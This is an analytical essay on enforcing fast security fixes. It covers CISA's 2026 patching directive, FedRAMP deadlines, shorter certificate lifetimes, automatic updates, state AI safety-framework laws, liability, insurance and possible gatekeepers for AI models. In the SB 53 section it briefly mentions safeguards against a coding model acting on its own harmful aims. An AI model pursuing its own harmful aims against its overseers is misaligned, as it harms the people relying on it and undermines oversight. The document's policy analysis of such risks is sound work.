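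Bitsight could see only about a fifth of the listed flaws, and agencies may already have been faster than other organisations before the directive. But CISA's own figures also show more improvement at federal agencies. Listed flaws that stayed exposed for 45 days or more fell by 72% there and by 31% at local governments and operators of critical infrastructure, according to SecurityWeek. Agencies improved even though the directive did not penalise missed deadlines, but nearly half of the most urgent flaws were still open after a week.

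In June 2026 CISA replaced these rules with Binding Operational Directive 26-04. For each flaw, an agency now asks whether outsiders can reach the affected system over a public network, whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue, whether attackers can automate the whole attack, and whether a successful attack would give them total or only partial control. CISA publishes the answers to the last three questions, so agencies have to work out only the first.

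Accounts of the directive differ on which flaws agencies must fix in three days. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), from a company that sells scanning software, puts every catalogued flaw that gives total control in this group. The law firm Wiley Rein mentions only flaws that meet all four conditions. The full table, which the security centre CERT/CC reproduces in *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, has 16 rows and fits neither description. Any three conditions are enough:

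| Conditions the flaw meets | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Any three, or all four | 3 days |
| Any two, except automatable with total control | 14 days |
| In the catalogue only | 14 days |
| Automatable with total control | 60 days |
| Exposed only, or automatable only | 60 days |
| Total control only, or none | Next major upgrade |

In the three-day group, the agency must also check for a break-in if the flaw is in the catalogue and gives an attacker total control. Deadlines change as circumstances change. For example, if an agency disconnects a system from the internet, a flaw that met three conditions may now meet only two, which gives the agency 14 days instead of three. This is a sensible reward, because disconnecting the system makes it safer immediately.

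At one agency that CISA examined, about 1% of flaws needed a fix within three days and more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to Federal News Network. CISA therefore hopes the new rules will create no extra work overall. But at that rate, an agency with 200,000 unpatched flaws across its machines would still have to fix 2,000 within three days. CISA has not named the agency it examined or said how typical it is.

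Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue, doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet a three-day deadline today. Wiley Rein calls the timelines "bordering on unrealistic" in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) and notes that the guidance doesn't cover flaws that have no patch. Checking for a break-in adds work. Inside Privacy describes recommended steps that start within two hours of a flaw's listing and end with a written report by the third day, so an agency would need skilled staff available at weekends. CISA replies that it chose three days over 24 hours because it believes agencies can manage that.

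The deadlines become binding on 7 December 2026, so nobody can yet measure compliance. Agencies have already had some practice with deadlines. On Tuesday 27 October, *Federal agencies have until Thursday to fix website security flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described flaws that could let hackers take over government web servers without a password.

The directive is also deliberately less strict about systems inside an agency's network than about those at its edge. Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to “patch smarter”* (2026) explains that this is because attackers who are already inside mostly use stolen passwords and poor settings rather than unpatched flaws.

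CISA can set deadlines for fixing the flaws in its catalogue because each one has an identification number and a known remedy, and scanners can check compliance. A government that ordered AI companies to fix a jailbreak within three days would have no common catalogue of jailbreaks and no easy way to confirm the fix.

People who find flaws also set deadlines, but for vendors rather than deployers. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, used to give vendors 90 days to write a patch and another 30 to distribute it. It now publishes flaws after 90 days in total and will cut this to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028, according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*. Anthropic, which had a large backlog of unpatched findings, is moving from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. Both companies argue that AI makes others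 more likely to find the same flaw in the meantime. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins expects software maintainers to burn out and give up.

### Buyers who can withdraw their business

CISA can't give orders to private cloud companies, but FedRAMP, which certifies their services for federal agencies, can pass CISA's deadlines on to them.

In early May 2026 FedRAMP (2026) promised providers clear expectations through the end of 2028, so they could plan without worrying that it would disrupt them. Six weeks later, after CISA's directive, FedRAMP brought its new rules on flaws forward. Providers must now adopt them by 7 December 2026 instead of 1 June 2027, and the grace period ends on 7 March 2027 instead of 1 January 2028. A provider that needs the grace period has to follow a correction plan, and every agency will hear about it. Once the grace period ends, FedRAMP will revoke the certification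 of any service that doesn't follow the rules.

The EU did the opposite with its high-risk AI rules, postponing them because the standards were late. FedRAMP was in a better position to speed up, since it had published a first draft in August 2025 and let providers try a later version for several months. But it broke a promise about timing, so providers may now prepare earlier for any rule they see in draft, or they may stop believing FedRAMP's dates.

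The rules are less strict than the threat of revocation suggests. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) states that providers "MUST" continuously look for flaws and deal with them, but only that they "SHOULD" meet the deadlines, which range from 12 hours to 192 days depending on the flaw and the class of certification. The June notice allows providers to miss CISA's dates for valid technical reasons. Providers will lose their certification for ignoring the process, but probably not for sometimes being late while following it.

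Under one of the rules, if a provider's security record no longer describes a safeguard accurately, the provider has to treat the mismatch as a flaw and correct it.

Some companies have told FedRAMP that they don't have the resources to fix dangerous flaws within days. Its director, Pete Waterman, answered that such companies should not be allowed to sell to agencies (SC Media, *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies*, 2026). *FedRAMP pushes new cyber vulnerability rules to keep pace with AI* (Doubleday, November) described providers as scrambling to adopt the rules. This is good evidence that the threat got their attention, but not that their services are safer. Rojas (2026), in *FedRAMP NTC-0014*, argues that at its best the change pushes providers to deal first with what attackers can reach and exploit. A provider in a hurry could instead buy software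 that produces the required reports and change little about how its engineers work.

A buyer can also suspend a requirement that burdens its suppliers. The Pentagon had planned to require many contractors to pass an outside security assessment before they could win contracts, starting in November 2026. Holland & Knight's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (2026) reports that the Pentagon suspended the requirement in July because of the burden on suppliers, especially small ones. The US Small Business Administration put the cost at up to nearly $600,000 for a single firm. At that cost, a contractor that makes $200,000 a year from defence work would need three years to earn the money back, and might stop bidding instead. The Pentagon still requires contractors to assess themselves, which is cheaper but much less reliable.

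Federal purchasing already affects AI vendors. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, was the first company to earn FedRAMP's mid-level certification under the new rules. ChatGPT and a government version of Google's Gemini have certifications from a pilot phase, and Anthropic has products in the queue, according to FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*. These certifications cover the security of the cloud service, so a chatbot that flatters its users or helps with a weapon could still run on a certified service. Agencies could add conditions on model behaviour to their contracts, but they would first need a test that vendors accept.

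### Browser makers and expiring certificates

A browser accepts a website's certificate only if it trusts the company that issued it. This gives a few browser makers great power over the issuers. In 2011 a hacker broke into the Dutch issuer DigiNotar and created hundreds of false certificates, and somebody used one to spy on Google users in Iran. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it went bankrupt within weeks.

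A certificate issuer can now lose browsers' trust without being hacked. In June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, a well-known issuer, after years of smaller failures and unkept promises to improve. Existing certificates continued to work until they expired, so Entrust's customers had time to find another supplier. By the following January, Entrust had agreed to sell this part of its business. Google also issues certificates, so a rejected issuer might suspect its motives, but other browser makers took action against Entrust too.

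Browser makers have also used their power to shorten the life of certificates. In 2019 the issuers voted down a proposal to cut the maximum from 825 days to about 13 months. Apple then announced that its browser would reject longer certificates anyway, and the limit took effect in 2020. In April 2025 issuers and browser makers agreed on further cuts, with no votes against:

| Issued on or after | Maximum lifetime | Minimum renewals a year (average) |
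|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2020 | 398 days | 0.9 |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 1.8 |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 3.7 |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 7.8 |

Suppose a company has 500 certificates and its staff need an hour to renew each one by hand. Renewals take about 460 hours a year at the old limit and nearly 3,900 at 47 days, which is roughly the working time of two full-time employees. Automatic renewal software is then clearly cheaper, even if it takes several months to set up, so the company has a reason to automate without being ordered to.

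Expiry also helps keep a standard current. New rules for certificates usually apply only to those issued afterwards, so with the 398-day limit, a certificate issued just before a rule changed could remain in use for another 13 months. From 2029, that period will be at most seven weeks. Browser makers can also punish a bad issuer with less disruption if its existing certificates expire soon.

The main danger is that somebody forgets to renew a certificate. In December 2018, an expired certificate in Ericsson equipment cut off mobile data for many of the 32 million customers of O2, a British network. Automation should make this rarer, but some older devices can't renew certificates automatically, and a fault in the renewal software could affect every certificate at once. The first reduction in certificate lifetimes took effect only in March, so it's too early to say how companies are coping.

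Permission to run an AI model could expire in the same way. For example, a cloud host might require vendors to pass an up-to-date jailbreak test every 90 days, and vendors would soon automate the test. But most certificates confirm only that somebody controls a website, which a computer can check in seconds, whereas a jailbreak test costs more and is less conclusive. The host would also find it harder to switch off a model that fails, since a hospital may depend on it.

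### Automatic updates

Updates spread fastest when the user doesn't have to do anything. *Why Silent Updates Boost Web Browser Security* (Duebendorfer and Frei, 2009) used records from Google's servers to measure which browser versions people were running. Three weeks after a new release, 97% of Chrome users had it, compared with 85% for Firefox, 53% for Safari and 24% for Opera. Chrome installed updates silently. Firefox downloaded them and prompted the user to restart, while Opera users had to install them manually.

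Duebendorfer worked for Google, and the people who chose Chrome in its first year may have been unusually keen on new software. That could explain some of the gap between Chrome and Firefox, but hardly the gap of more than 70 points between Chrome and Opera. The figures also fit the evidence on DNSSEC, which was far more common at providers that switched it on by default.

Automatic updates require little effort from users but take away some of their control, and a faulty one can do as much damage as CrowdStrike's did in 2024. People who have lost work to an unexpected restart may turn updates off altogether, which leaves them worse off than if the vendor had asked first.

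Vendors can already update hosted AI models for everyone, but deployers often choose the safeguards around a model, so defaults matter more there. Microsoft's cloud service, for example, filters requests to OpenAI's models unless the customer changes the settings, and customers need Microsoft's approval to switch the filters off completely. People who download an open model usually get no filter unless they add one. If the popular programs for running open models came with a self-updating filter switched on by default, many small firms would probably leave it on, though anyone could still remove it.

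### Laws that hold companies to their own frameworks

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It applies to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models above a very high threshold of computing power. The framework must cover, among other things, how the company tests for catastrophic risk, what it does about the risks it finds, and how it protects its models from theft. The company must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of any important change, publish the new text and the reasons for the change. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

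New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither state's fines are large for the companies covered, since $1 million is at most 0.2% of any such company's revenue. The EU can fine the vendor of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

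In the best-known dispute so far, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI was treating the model as highly capable in cybersecurity, and the group argued that OpenAI's own framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting on its own harmful aims. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that can also work independently for long periods. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. No fine seems to have followed under SB 53 or any similar law.

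A law that punishes companies for breaking their own rules gives them a reason to write vague ones. If a company commits to fixing serious jailbreaks within seven days and takes three weeks, an investigator can easily show that it broke its commitment. If it had only committed to fixing them "promptly", it might successfully argue that three weeks was prompt enough.

SB 53 limits this problem in a few ways. A company can't leave out an awkward subject entirely, and it must publicly explain a change from "will" to "may" if the change is important. The law also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company risks breaking the law if it uses reassuring language to hide a known danger. But SB 53 sets no minimum for most of the promises. A company could comply with a framework that would score close to zero in Stelling and colleagues' assessment, as long as the framework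 mentions the required subjects.

Privacy policies offer a longer record. For more than twenty years, the US Federal Trade Commission has punished companies that break their published policies. *Privacy Policies over Time* (Amos and colleagues, 2021), a study of about a million policies, found that they had more than doubled in length in two decades and become somewhat harder to read. New privacy laws explain part of this, and longer policies aren't necessarily vaguer. Still, the threat of punishment didn't lead companies to make short, clear promises.

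AI companies now publish separate documents for legal purposes, such as Anthropic's compliance framework for SB 53. This lets them be ambitious in one document and careful in the one that regulators enforce. It may be the best outcome available under such a law, because the alternative could be a single cautious document. However, readers may not realise which promises the state can enforce.

The evidence therefore mostly supports the objection, though it doesn't make the laws useless. xAI and Google DeepMind loosened their wording before SB 53 was signed, so companies write vaguely even without the threat of a fine. The Midas Project could make its complaint only because OpenAI's text was specific enough to argue about. If the attorney general requires companies to explain ambiguous promises, vagueness will protect them less. But if companies win these disputes by pointing to their own unclear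 drafting, they will probably write the next frameworks less clearly. Legislators could avoid the problem by writing some minimum promises into the law, or by having auditors judge whether a framework is adequate as well as whether the company follows it.

### Liability and insurance

The threat of a lawsuit can make a company act quickly. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. A week later the company announced parental controls, and they were available by the end of September. OpenAI may have been working on them already, and the case also brought a lot of bad publicity, so it's hard to say how much the legal risk contributed. Lawsuits work best when a particular person has clearly suffered harm. They work poorly for risks spread over millions of people, or for catastrophes too large for the company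 to pay for.

Insurers could charge companies more for slow updating before anything goes wrong. In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared its clients' security questionnaires with their claims. Companies that patched serious flaws within seven days were about half as likely to have an incident, but only 24% patched that quickly. Those companies were probably more careful in other ways too. The comparison gives insurers a reason to reward fast patching, but it doesn't show that insurance makes companies patch faster. *US cuts cyber patch window to three days as AI threats rise* (Rosanes, 2026) suggests that CISA's directive may give insurers a convenient benchmark, although it doesn't bind them.

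Some insurers have started by declining to cover AI risk, and in 2025 several asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies. An exclusion gives a company a reason to be careful, because it would have to pay for the damage itself. But the insurer then has no reason to inspect the company or tell it what to improve.

### Who could be AI's gatekeeper?

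In AI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google come closest to the position of the browser makers, since many businesses use AI models through their cloud services. They could refuse to carry a model whose vendor doesn't follow a named standard, or remove it within hours. But Amazon and Google have invested heavily in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, so they would lose money by enforcing such a rule against the most important vendors. Customers also can't replace a model as easily as a website can replace its certificate, because they have to test the new model on their own work.

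App stores have used this sort of power before. In November 2018 Apple removed the social network Tumblr from its store after child abuse images got past Tumblr's filters. A month later Tumblr banned almost all adult content, which went far beyond the original problem and drove away many users. Google's store already has a small AI standard, which requires apps that generate content to let users report offensive results. But app stores have no control over a model that a company connects directly to its own software, or over a chatbot that people open in a browser.

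Large buyers can ask for almost anything in a contract, including that a vendor add or remove safeguards. The US Department of Defense, one of the biggest buyers in the world, fell out with Anthropic because the company would not drop its limits on using its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

None of these gatekeepers has much control over downloaded open-weight models. But the largest ones need several expensive chips, so many businesses run them on computers rented from a cloud host, and the host could require an up-to-date filter. That might cover a good share of ordinary commercial use, but an attacker could avoid it by running a smaller model on their own computer or using a host in another country that advertises having no filters.
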